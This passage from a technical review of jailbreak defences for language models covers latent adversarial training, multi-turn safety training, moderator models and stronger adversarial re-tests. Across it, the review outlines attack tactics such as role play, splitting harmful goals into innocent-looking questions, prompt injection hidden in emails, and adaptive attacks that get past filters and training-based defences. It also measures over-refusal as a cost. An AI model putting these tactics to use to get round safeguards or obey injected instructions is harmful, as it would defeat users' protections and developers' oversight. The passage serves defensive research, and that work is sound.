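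The nuclear norm is also larger when the columns point in different directions. Take two columns of length 2. If both are (2, 0), the singular values are 2.83 and 0, which sum to 2.83. If they are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the singular values are 2 and 2, and the sum is 4. In general,

$$\|C\|_*\le\sum_k\|c_k\|_2$$

with equality only when the columns are all perpendicular. The search therefore gains little from finding the same failure 64 times.

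After ten search steps, the program updates the weights 20 times to train the model to refuse harmful requests whichever direction the program adds. On harmless requests, it applies the same kind of KL penalty as Sheshadri and colleagues, but with the perturbation in place.

The search objective does not measure harm, and a large change at layer 20 could simply produce nonsense, so Chen, Wang and colleagues tracked the model's replies during one search. The share of harmful replies rose from 17% with the random starting directions to 72% after two steps, and then stayed between 62% and 72%. The harmful replies also became more varied in meaning, but the columns of $C$ became less varied. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions among them, fell from 55 to 42 over the search. The random directions were already diverse but mostly harmless, so the search mainly made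 them effective without losing too much of that diversity.

### Results and the test of diversity

The table gives some of the results, with StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench requests that the model refused. Lower is better throughout. CodeChameleon is an attack that disguises a request as a programming task.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Targeted LAT | DAT | Target-free LAT |
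|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CodeChameleon | 23.34 | 19.87 | 19.42 | 6.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTFuzz | 25.68 | 7.55 | 6.71 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Over-refusal | 5.58 | 21.51 | 15.35 | 12.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | CodeChameleon | 22.34 | 19.24 | 18.96 | 8.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | Over-refusal | 9.97 | 38.44 | 27.43 | 19.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Over-refusal | 1.21 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 4.15 |

The CodeChameleon results fit the argument about coverage best. The earlier methods barely reduced the attack's score, while target-free LAT reduced it by about two thirds on each of the three models. Some of the learned directions also made the model answer harmful requests in code, so the training had included that kind of failure. But target-free LAT did worse than targeted LAT on Llama against an attack that supplies examples of harmful answers, which scored 7.48 against target-free LAT and 6.75 against targeted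 LAT.

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B to test whether diversity causes the improvement. The first was trained without perturbations, the second with a single targeted direction, the third with all 512 directions from a larger search, and the fourth with only the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The version with 64 directions was as robust as the version with 512, and both were more robust than the other two. They conclude that behavioural coverage matters, rather than the raw number of directions.

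The experiment shows that most of the 512 directions were redundant, but not that the 64 had to be diverse, because no version was trained on 64 similar or randomly chosen directions. In a separate test of the method's settings, the gains were already levelling off at 64 directions without any selection for dissimilarity, so perhaps any 64 directions from this search would do. The single-direction version doesn't show whether diversity was necessary either, since it differed in both the number of directions and the way the search found them.

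### How much these models over-refuse

LATPC addresses over-refusal with a separate step after training. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to distinguish OR-Bench requests that look harmful from plainly harmless ones. During inference, if the classifier labels a request as harmful-looking, LATPC shifts the activation by the smallest amount that changes the label.

This calibration lowered over-refusal from 52.3% to 36.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral-7B. Yi and colleagues report 26.2% for the calibrated Llama model in their main results but do not explain the difference. Without calibration, LATPC over-refused more than targeted LAT did. The classifier was trained on data from the benchmark that supplied the test questions, so it may work less well on other harmless requests.

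Calibration had an inconsistent effect on safety. It lowered the success rate of an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search from 67.9% to 13.8% on Llama, but raised it from 10.7% to 26.4% on Mistral. The classifier saw only harmless requests in training, so it was not trained to leave harmful ones alone and may push some of them towards compliance, which would explain the increase. The fall on Llama is harder to explain and may not be general, since the same attack succeeded against the calibrated Llama model 63% of the time with AdvBench requests.

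Measurements of over-refusal differ widely between papers, even for the same starting model. The next table gives the percentage of harmless requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused. The XSTest figures are 100 minus the reported compliance rate.

| Source | Test | Untrained | Targeted LAT | The source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues | XSTest | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 (ReFAT) |
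| Hu and colleagues | XSTest | 34.0 | 55.6 | 53.6 (DAT) |
| Yi and colleagues | OR-Bench | 10.0 | 44.6 | 26.2 (LATPC) |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | OR-Bench | 7.4 | 38.4 | 16.6 (steering) |

The two XSTest rows differ by 31 percentage points for the untrained model, so they can't be measuring the same thing. ReFAT's evaluation used three classifiers built to judge whether an answer is safe, not whether a refusal is unnecessary. Its training data also included 150 XSTest examples. When other researchers applied ReFAT to the same Llama model, the model refused 29.2% of harmless OR-Bench requests in the LATPC paper and 29.9% in the target-free one. ReFAT's original result therefore looks too favourable.

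On OR-Bench, the newer methods consistently over-refuse less than targeted LAT on Llama, but still at least about twice as much as the untrained model. Some of the improvement may come from the training data. Target-free LAT trained on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench requests, separate from the test questions, and the steering network trained on 500 OR-Bench requests. If the competing methods did not get the same examples, they were at a disadvantage unrelated to their adversaries.

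### Weaknesses in the comparisons

In each of these papers, the people who proposed the new method also ran the older ones. The two papers by Chen, Wang and colleagues show how much a comparison can depend on those runs. In May 2026, they reported that targeted LAT made Mistral-7B refuse 32.3% of harmless OR-Bench requests, but in October they reported 4.67%. TAP's score against targeted LAT rose from 8.27 to 19.27, although its score on the untrained model was 65.49 both times. Target-free LAT's over-refusal rate of 4.15% would be a great improvement on the May figure but is hardly an improvement on the October one.

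The October tests also used seven existing single-turn attacks, none designed to defeat the new defence. The May paper did include such an attack. On Mistral-7B, GCG scored 63.34 against the untrained model and 7.10 against the steering defence. When GCG optimised its suffix with the steering switched on, its score rose to 12.55, and when it also searched for places where the steering was weak, it rose to 15.54. The defence remained useful, but an informed attacker scored about twice as high as in the standard test. Target-free LAT's low scores may likewise understate how well an informed attacker would do.

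The experiments with target-free LAT cover only three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that LAT in general adds a vector to an activation, which explores only straight lines around the states the model already produces. Real jailbreaks probably lead to a more complicated set of states. Their own method adds the same vector at every token of every request, although a written jailbreak can affect each token differently and its effect can depend on what the request says.

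## Training models on whole conversations

Latent adversarial training perturbs one request at a time, and researchers have tested it almost entirely against single-turn attacks. Multi-turn safety alignment trains a model on whole conversations, so it learns to resist harm that builds up over several messages.

### Why the last reply is not enough

The simplest approach treats a recorded attack as fixed context and trains the model to reply safely to the last message. One of two objections to this in *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is that harm accumulates over the conversation. The model's earlier answers may each look acceptable but together give the attacker most of what the last step needs, and training on the last reply alone does not change them.

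The other is covariate shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. Recorded conversations contain replies from an earlier version of the model, or from a different model. As training changes the model's answers, its real conversations become less like the recordings. If it now answers the second message more cautiously, an attacker will write a different third message, and the training data may contain nothing like the conversation that follows.

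Both objections are reasons to train on conversations that the current model takes part in, and to judge each reply by what it leads to later in the conversation. Guo and colleagues propose a method, also called MTSA (multi-turn safety alignment), that does both.

### An attacker and a target that train together

MTSA trains a target model alongside a red-team model that attacks it. The red-team model starts as Zephyr 7B. Guo and colleagues sorted existing multi-turn attacks into four strategies: asking about the opposite of the real goal, splitting the goal into harmless-looking questions, role play, and a mixture of these. They wrote a few examples of each and used them to generate 400 attack conversations.

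Before each question in these conversations, the attacker writes notes on what the target's last answer revealed and which approach to try next. The target sees only the question. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the red-team model on the 100 conversations that least resembled one another, because this gave the best combination of harmful replies and varied attacks after a round of further training. An attacker trained on the same data without the planning notes drew less harmful replies.

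The two models then train together for three rounds. In each round, the red-team model pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns, and the training data also include 1,000 harmless prompts. At selected turns, the program generates alternative messages and continues the conversation from each. Both models learn to prefer the message that led to the better ending. In the first round, the target is still too compliant to produce many safe replies, so the program rewrites the harmful ones using a safety prompt. In later rounds, it samples the alternatives from the target itself.

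The target's reward combines safety with helpfulness, so refusing everything should score badly. The red-team model's reward rises with the probability that a safety classifier labels the result unsafe. It also includes a bonus for variety, which discourages the model from repeating one successful attack.

### The future-reward loss

Suppose the conversation so far is $s_h$, and the target could give either of two replies, $r_h$ or $r'_h$. The program continues the conversation from each reply to the end and scores the two endings. The resulting rewards, $R$ and $R'$, estimate each reply's expected future reward, $Q$.

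Training should raise the expected future reward without moving the model far from its previous version. If $\pi_t$ is the model before the update and $\pi_{t+1}$ the model after it, the best compromise satisfies

$$Q(s_h,r_h)=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log Z(s_h)+\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(r_h\mid s_h)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the model may move. The term $Z(s_h)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference between the two log-ratios:

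$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(r_h\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(r'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(r'_h\mid s_h)}$$

At the optimum, $\Delta/\eta$ equals the difference in expected future reward. The natural loss is the squared error between the two sides, with the sampled rewards standing in for $Q$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta}-(R-R')\right)^2$$

Guo and colleagues describe their loss as a least-squares problem, but their printed formula, $\Delta/\eta-(R-R')^2$, squares only the reward difference. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the rewards do not depend on the weights being trained, so minimising the printed formula would make $r_h$ less likely relative to $r'_h$ whichever reply was better.

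In an invented example, the target can answer a question at the third turn in general terms or in detail, and neither answer is harmful in itself. After the general answer, the conversation ends in a refusal and earns a reward of 0.8, while after the detailed answer it ends in a jailbreak and earns 0.3. The rewards differ by 0.5, so with $\eta=0.5$ the ideal $\Delta$ is 0.25. This multiplies the ratio of the general answer's probability to the detailed answer's by about 1.28.

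Before the update, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is 0.25. If the update makes the general answer 10% more likely and the detailed one 10% less likely, $\Delta$ becomes about 0.20 and the loss falls to 0.01. Under the printed formula, the same update would raise the loss from −0.25 to 0.15, so training would push the model back towards the detailed answer.

A single continuation gives a noisy estimate of how good a reply is. A squared loss can average out this noise over many examples, but the program builds its pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations it sampled, so the reward gaps in training probably exaggerate how much the replies themselves mattered.

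Guo and colleagues train the red-team model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. The training signal is only which question led to the better ending, not how much better it was.

### What MTSA achieved

Over the three rounds, the red-team model's average success rate on six target models rose from 58.1% to 63.9%. The best earlier attack in the test averaged 53.4%. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness, and only a 5 out of 5 counted as a success. Most of the improvement came from weaker models. The rate rose from 51.0% to 64.0% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 65.0% to 66.5% on GPT-4o and from 54.5% to 56.0% on Claude 3.5. With 200 requests per model, the last two gains amount to three requests each.

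The next table compares the two target models before and after training. CoSafe is a fixed set of multi-turn attacks, BeaverTails supplies single harmful requests, and RedQueen is a multi-turn attack that conceals the attacker's purpose.

| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
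| BeaverTails | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 12.5% | – | – |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 19.5% | – | – |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 28.3% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 25.2% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |

On Zephyr, MTSA reduced the success rates of ActorAttack and RedQueen by roughly two thirds or a little more, about the same proportion as for its own red-team model. This is good evidence that the model learned to resist more than the one attacker it was trained against. But the red-team model's four strategies came from a review of existing multi-turn attacks, so ActorAttack and RedQueen are not entirely independent of the training.

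The 23.5% result against MTSA's own attacker also comes from a weaker test than it looks. In each round, the models train on conversations between their previous versions, so the final attacker practised against the target as it stood after two rounds, then was tested against a target with one more round of training.

The evidence on over-refusal conflicts. According to the table, training reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts by 5.2 percentage points on Zephyr and 8.8 on Llama 2. In the text, however, Guo and colleagues say that over-refusal rose by 5.62%. That rise may come from a harmless test set of their own, which they also mention. Without an explanation, it is unclear how much usefulness the models lost through training.

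In an outside comparison, *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained two newer models with a version of MTSA and got mixed results. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average share of unsafe replies over five test sets from 53.9% to 15.2%, but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 7.2% to 38.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered unsafe replies only from 40.1% to 30.8% and hardly changed over-refusal. This is not a full replication, because their version learned from future rewards but used DPO instead of the squared loss, and they trained all the methods in the comparison on the same data of their own. It suggests, however, that both the drop in unsafe replies and the rise in over-refusal depend heavily on the starting model.

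Guo and colleagues also did not fully test their case against training on the last reply. They do not report attack success for a model trained on the same conversations with only the last reply corrected. They did compare the number of tokens each approach processes, and MTSA processes about 20% more in total (they report 17%, having divided by the larger total). They also found that MTSA gave better combinations of safety and helpfulness than ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and a related method.

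### Training on recorded attacks

Running an attacker throughout training takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead generate attack conversations once, replace the harmful replies with safe ones and fine-tune a model on the result. This takes less compute and the dataset is easy to share, but the attacks no longer adapt as the model improves.

Ren and colleagues, who developed ActorAttack, released SafeMTData, a dataset for training models on whole conversations. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build a much larger one, XGuard-Train, which contains 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Conversations in both datasets average about five turns.

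They first showed that training on SafeMTData can protect a model against some multi-turn attacks but not others. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on it, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4% and Crescendo's fell from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. A developer who tested only ActorAttack and Crescendo would have concluded that the model was fairly safe in conversation.

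Rahman and colleagues compared the datasets by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions alone, on those instructions plus SafeMTData, and on those instructions plus 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations. The table gives the attack success rates from their main discussion.

| Attack | Ordinary data only | With SafeMTData | With XGuard-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 44.0% | 8.9% | 18.9% |
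| X-Teaming | 80.5% | 49.1% | 22.6% |
| Average | 62.3% | 29.0% | 20.8% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that produced it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData "overoptimizes" for ActorAttack, and the same concern applies to their own data. The average is a poor measure of protection against new attacks because each model faced one familiar attack and one unfamiliar one. Against the unfamiliar attack, SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success rate by 39% in relative terms, and XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's by 57%. XGuard-Train transferred better in this test, perhaps because its conversations are more varied, but it also supplied far more of them.

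On Qwen2.5-7B, neither dataset transferred well. Training on SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success rate only from 79.2% to 77.4%, and training on XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's from 21.4% to 18.2%. SafeMTData also reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70% to 33%.

The protection also depends on how extensive the attack is. When X-Teaming uses up to 50 plans and ten turns per conversation, Rahman and colleagues report success rates of 93.7% against the Llama model trained on SafeMTData and 52.2% against the one trained on XGuard-Train. Both rates are about twice those in the table, which apparently come from attacks with fewer plans or turns. They don't appear to have run the larger attack on the model trained without safety data, so its 80.5% can't serve as a baseline for these rates.

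He and colleagues found more transfer in a later comparison. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SafeMTData cut the success rate of TRACE, their reinforcement-learning attacker, from 87.8% to 28.3%. However, harmful replies to a set of adversarial single-turn prompts rose slightly, from 36.4% to 41.8%. The two studies used the same family of models and the same safety dataset, but got nearly opposite results on transfer to a stronger attack. A claim that a dataset generalises therefore needs tests with several attackers and starting models.

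### Correcting the middle of a conversation

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents MUSE-D, which uses recorded conversations but adds corrections before the final answer. Its training data come from an attack called MUSE-A, which explores possible conversations using Monte Carlo tree search, a method GPTFuzzer also uses. At each turn, the attacker can introduce related topics, split the goal into smaller questions, or adopt a perspective from which the question seems legitimate.

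The search also identifies dangerous turns. For each turn, the program divides the number of successful attacks that passed through it by the number of times it tried that turn. If six of ten conversations through a question ended in a jailbreak, the question's risk ratio is 0.6. When the ratio exceeds a threshold, the program has the model rewrite its reply at that point more safely, even if the original reply contained nothing harmful. It also has the model rewrite the final replies in successful attacks. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten replies.

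MTSA and MUSE-D both correct a reply based on what happens later in the conversation. MTSA trains on the size of the difference between two endings, while MUSE-D uses the later results to choose which replies to correct and then treats all corrections alike.

Yan and colleagues ran the search against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the resulting data to train that model and two others. They compared MUSE-D with standard DPO on HarmBench requests.

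| Model | Attack | Untrained | Standard DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE-A | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | ActorAttack | 13.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE-A | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

On the Llama models, standard DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The intermediate corrections helped greatly in only one case, ActorAttack on Qwen. Qwen also remained vulnerable to MUSE-A after training, even though that attack had supplied the training data. This fits the argument about covariate shift, since the recorded conversations contained Llama's replies, but Qwen was also the most vulnerable of the three models before training.

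He and colleagues tested the same idea more directly. They used TRACE's turn-by-turn credit to find earlier turns that an attack depended on, then trained one model with corrections to those turns and one without. With the corrections, the attack success rate was 15.7% rather than 17.6% for ActorAttack, 9.4% rather than 10.1% for TRACE, and 1.9% rather than 1.3% for MUSE-A. On 159 requests, that is three fewer successes for ActorAttack, one fewer for TRACE and one more for MUSE-A. These experiments give only weak evidence that correcting earlier turns helps beyond correcting the endings, although it is a sensible response to gradual escalation.

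In both studies, conversational training also protected models against some single-prompt attacks. MUSE-D reduced PAIR's success rate to 2% or less on all three models that Yan and colleagues tested. It helped much less against requests disguised as code, whose success rate on Llama-3-8B fell only from 27.5% to 26.0%. Translated requests still worked about 75% of the time on Qwen, as often as before the training. Training on conversations in ordinary English evidently did little to protect the models against unusual formats, as mismatched generalization would predict. In the comparison by He and colleagues, MUSE-D lowered the rate of harmful replies to adversarial single-turn prompts from 36.4% to 13.4%.

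### A separate moderator

Many organisations can't retrain the model they use because it is closed or they lack the hardware. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train a small moderator model to monitor the conversation. Their system, STREAM, adds a warning to the user's message when it detects hidden malicious intent, and the main model still generates the reply.

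The training data consist of 2,177 conversations from known attacks, including ActorAttack and Chain of Attack, which moves step by step from harmless questions to harmful ones. Human annotators labelled each turn for malicious intent, type of harm and severity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to explain their labels, and the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result.

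The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, whereas the moderator has to infer it. Their labels may help the moderator recognise early steps in an attack, but may also train it to flag questions that look malicious only in hindsight.

| Attack on GPT-4.1 | No moderator | Same small model, untrained | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88% | 82% | 18% |
| ActorAttack | 62% | 58% | 14% |
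| X-Teaming | 100% | 98% | 90% |

The training mattered, because the same small model gave almost no protection without it (middle column). STREAM also beat several existing moderators, including Llama Guard. But X-Teaming still nearly always succeeded, and results on two other target models were similar. STREAM's good result against ActorAttack is partly due to being tested on familiar material. X-Teaming retries after a setback, so an occasional warning may only slow it down.

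STREAM lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU from 91.3% to 87.2%. Kuo and colleagues consider the model's abilities comparable with and without it, but four points is a noticeable loss when the moderator shouldn't be adding warnings to exam questions at all. It was probably adding them to some. Measuring how often this happens would take a direct test on harmless conversations, which neither MMLU nor GSM8K provides.

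### Rewarding only the decision

ShallowDefend, Ma and colleagues' method, returns to training the model itself but reduces the safety signal to one word. It builds on earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, which is why prefilling works. Ma and colleagues use this weakness by having the model start each turn with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse, before it replies.

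The training conversations come either from known attacks or from ordinary dialogues, so the correct decision is known in advance. On the last turn, the model gets a reward of 1 if its decision is correct and 0 if it isn't, so no judge has to read the reply. A decision without a reply gets no reward, because the model could otherwise write "refuse" and stop. Each turn also has its own length limit, because with only an overall limit the model learned to pad its early replies until no room remained for the difficult last one.

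In a second version, a judge scores the reply and the model may also choose to redirect the user safely. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, first averaged over five test sets and then for one of them, MHJ, a collection of human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. For XSTest and XSB, which measure over-refusal, it shows the share of safe prompts refused.

| Model and training | Average safe | MHJ safe | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
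|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Decision reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Decision reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The better of the two versions beat the retrained MTSA and MUSE-D on both models. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but with the decision reward both models refused more than half of the safe prompts in XSB. Some of the added safety may come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

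Their ablations suggest that the decision matters. Without training, the new instructions raised Llama's average only to 66.3%. A model trained with the judge reward but without the decision line did worse on MHJ than the original model.

ShallowDefend trains only the last turn, an approach Guo and colleagues had argued against. Spreading the reward over all the turns made the model less safe. The likely explanation is that covariate shift matters more than which turn is corrected. During training, the model writes its own replies to the earlier messages, so the last turn follows a conversation it might have had. The weak results for intermediate corrections also support this, although no study has compared the two explanations directly.

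### How much these tests say about unseen attackers

The methods differ greatly in their training signals and in the attacks those signals are based on. The last column of the table gives one result for each method against an attack from another source.

| Method | What the training corrects | Source of the training attacks | Success of another attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA (Guo and colleagues) | Replies, scored by how the conversation ends | Its own red-team model | RedQueen on Zephyr 7B: 57.5% to 19.5% |
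| SafeMTData (Rahman and colleagues) | Replies in recorded attacks | ActorAttack | X-Teaming on Llama-3.1-8B: 80.5% to 49.1% |
| XGuard-Train (Rahman and colleagues) | Replies in recorded attacks | X-Teaming | ActorAttack on Llama-3.1-8B: 44.0% to 18.9% |
| MUSE-D (Yan and colleagues) | Final answers and risky earlier replies | MUSE-A | ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B: 57.0% to 14.5% |
| STREAM (Kuo and colleagues) | Warnings from a separate moderator | ActorAttack, Chain of Attack and others | X-Teaming on GPT-4.1: 100% to 90% |
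| ShallowDefend (Ma and colleagues) | The decision on the last turn | Five families of attack | MHJ on Llama-3.1-8B: 62.0% to 41.5% |

A model that had only memorised its training attacks would not show these reductions, but their size depends heavily on the test attack. ActorAttack appears in four of the six rows, twice as a source of training attacks and twice as the test attack, and defences generally look good against it. The improvement is much smaller against X-Teaming, which retries more persistently.

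An attack that is absent from the training data can still be similar to it. ShallowDefend's training used no MHJ conversations, but two of its five attack families follow tactics from the study that released MHJ. A stricter experiment would leave out of training every attack that uses a given tactic, such as role play, and then test the model on that tactic alone.

Ma and colleagues also tested ShallowDefend with replayed scripts, in which the attacker's messages stay the same whatever the model answers. If the model refuses the second message, the third may refer to help it never gave. A person would notice the refusal and try something else, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested against adaptive attackers. Guo and colleagues likewise describe their fixed safety tests as inadequate for changing conditions.

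MTSA already includes most of the components for a harder test. After the third round, Guo and colleagues could have frozen the target and kept training the red-team model against it until the red-team model's success rate stopped rising. That rate would still describe only one kind of attacker, but it would show whether the 23.5% came from a lasting improvement or from a red-team model that had been trained only against the previous round's target.

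## Re-testing published defences with stronger attackers

The researchers who proposed the defences described so far also ran most of the tests on them. Other groups have since attacked several of these defences, and similar ones, with more effort, and most did far worse than their original papers reported.

### What a failed attack shows

To claim that a model can be jailbroken is to claim that at least one input works. Let $B$ be the set of inputs an attacker could produce within some budget, and let the judge $c$ return 1 when the reply $f(x)$ fulfils the harmful request $y$. The claim is then

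$$\exists x\in B:\ c(f(x),y)=1$$

One example proves it, provided the reply really is harmful. To claim that a model is robust is to claim that no input in $B$ works:

$$\forall x\in B:\ c(f(x),y)=0$$

Nobody can try every input in $B$, so the evidence for robustness is always a search that found nothing. Its value depends on how likely the search was to find a working input if one existed. If that probability is $s$, and $\pi$ is the probability one gave to the existence of a working input beforehand, then after a failed search

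$$P(\text{exists}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.9. A failed weak search with $s=0.3$ lowers the probability only to 0.86, while a failed strong search with $s=0.95$ lowers it to 0.31. Repeating the weak search helps little if it fails for the same reason each time, for instance because it only tries prompts like those in the defence's training data.

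A static attack, which replays old prompts, is usually a weak test of a defence because the prompts worked on other models and the developer may have trained against them. Running GCG or PAIR afresh on the defended model is a harder test because it tailors the prompts to that model, but the method itself is not adapted to the defence. A fully adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the method accordingly. Security researchers normally assume an adaptive attacker because a real one can act after the defence is in place.

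### Expert humans against four defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks by professional testers on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sheshadri and colleagues had produced one of them with latent adversarial training. Another used DeRTa, which extends refusal training to later points in a reply. The other two were based on Circuit Breakers, a method from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

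Circuit Breakers uses training to change the internal states that would lead a model to harmful text, so that they no longer resemble the original ones, while keeping its states on harmless text much the same. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, it tends to stop partway or produce gibberish. The open version is called representation rerouting (RR), and Cygnet is a closed model that combines RR with other methods.

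The testers used an ordinary chat interface to attempt 240 HarmBench requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it. Li, Han and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open models, using HarmBench's default settings.

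| Defence | Human testers | GCG | GPTFuzzer | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Circuit Breakers (RR) | 51.7% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |

In its developers' automated results, Cygnet appeared safer than RR, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often. Differences in skill between the groups of testers may explain some of this, but the automated scores were evidently a poor guide even to which defence was stronger.

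Successful attacks on the latent-trained model took 17.3 minutes on average. The 75.4% success rate is conservative, because GPT-4o rejected about one in nine of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the rate would have been about 85%.

The study doesn't show why the humans did better than the automated attacks, because the humans also had several turns and up to three people could work on one request. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, though some of them might have worked as a single message. Li, Han and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison.

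It also does not show how much the defences helped, because the testers did not attack the original Llama 3 model under the same conditions. One tester found the latent-trained model harder to break than most models, while another thought it only marginally harder than the normal Llama 3. The results are strong evidence that latent adversarial training did not stop a skilled person who had half an hour, but they do not suggest that it was useless.

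After removing sensitive material, the researchers released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts. These conversations make up the MHJ dataset, which Ma and colleagues replayed as a static attack against ShallowDefend.

### Twelve defences and better-resourced attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is a larger re-test of twelve published defences by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers attacked them using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and an online competition for human attackers with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

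Most of the twelve defences address prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, prompt injection involves someone else hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
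| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% on each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

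Static tests had found much lower attack success rates. In the same simulated office tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's original paper reported 2%. The search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full details.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence against only one or two of the four kinds of attacker, choosing those they expected to work best. One successful method is enough to show that a defence is unsafe, though a study claiming that a defence was safe would need to test more. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand. This matters because attacks optimised against an automatic scorer can fool the scorer without breaking the defence.

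On a selected group of tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people were competing against one program, but it does show that the automated attack missed weaknesses that people could find. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

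The study provides less evidence about jailbreak training than its headline result suggests. Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defences against jailbreaks, and the human competition dealt only with prompt injection. The study did not test latent adversarial training or any method for training on whole conversations.

Nasr and colleagues also present the failure of Circuit Breakers as evidence that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. But Zou, Phan and colleagues designed the method not to depend on particular attacks, and trained it on examples of harmful answers. Its failure is therefore better evidence against the broader hope that developers can make a model safe by altering its internal states, without searching for attacks that defeat it.

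### Seven tests of Circuit Breakers

Several groups have attacked the RR model because it is openly available, so it is the best case for seeing how much results depend on the attacker. Zou, Phan and colleagues tested it with plain requests and nine attacks. The average success rate was 3.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

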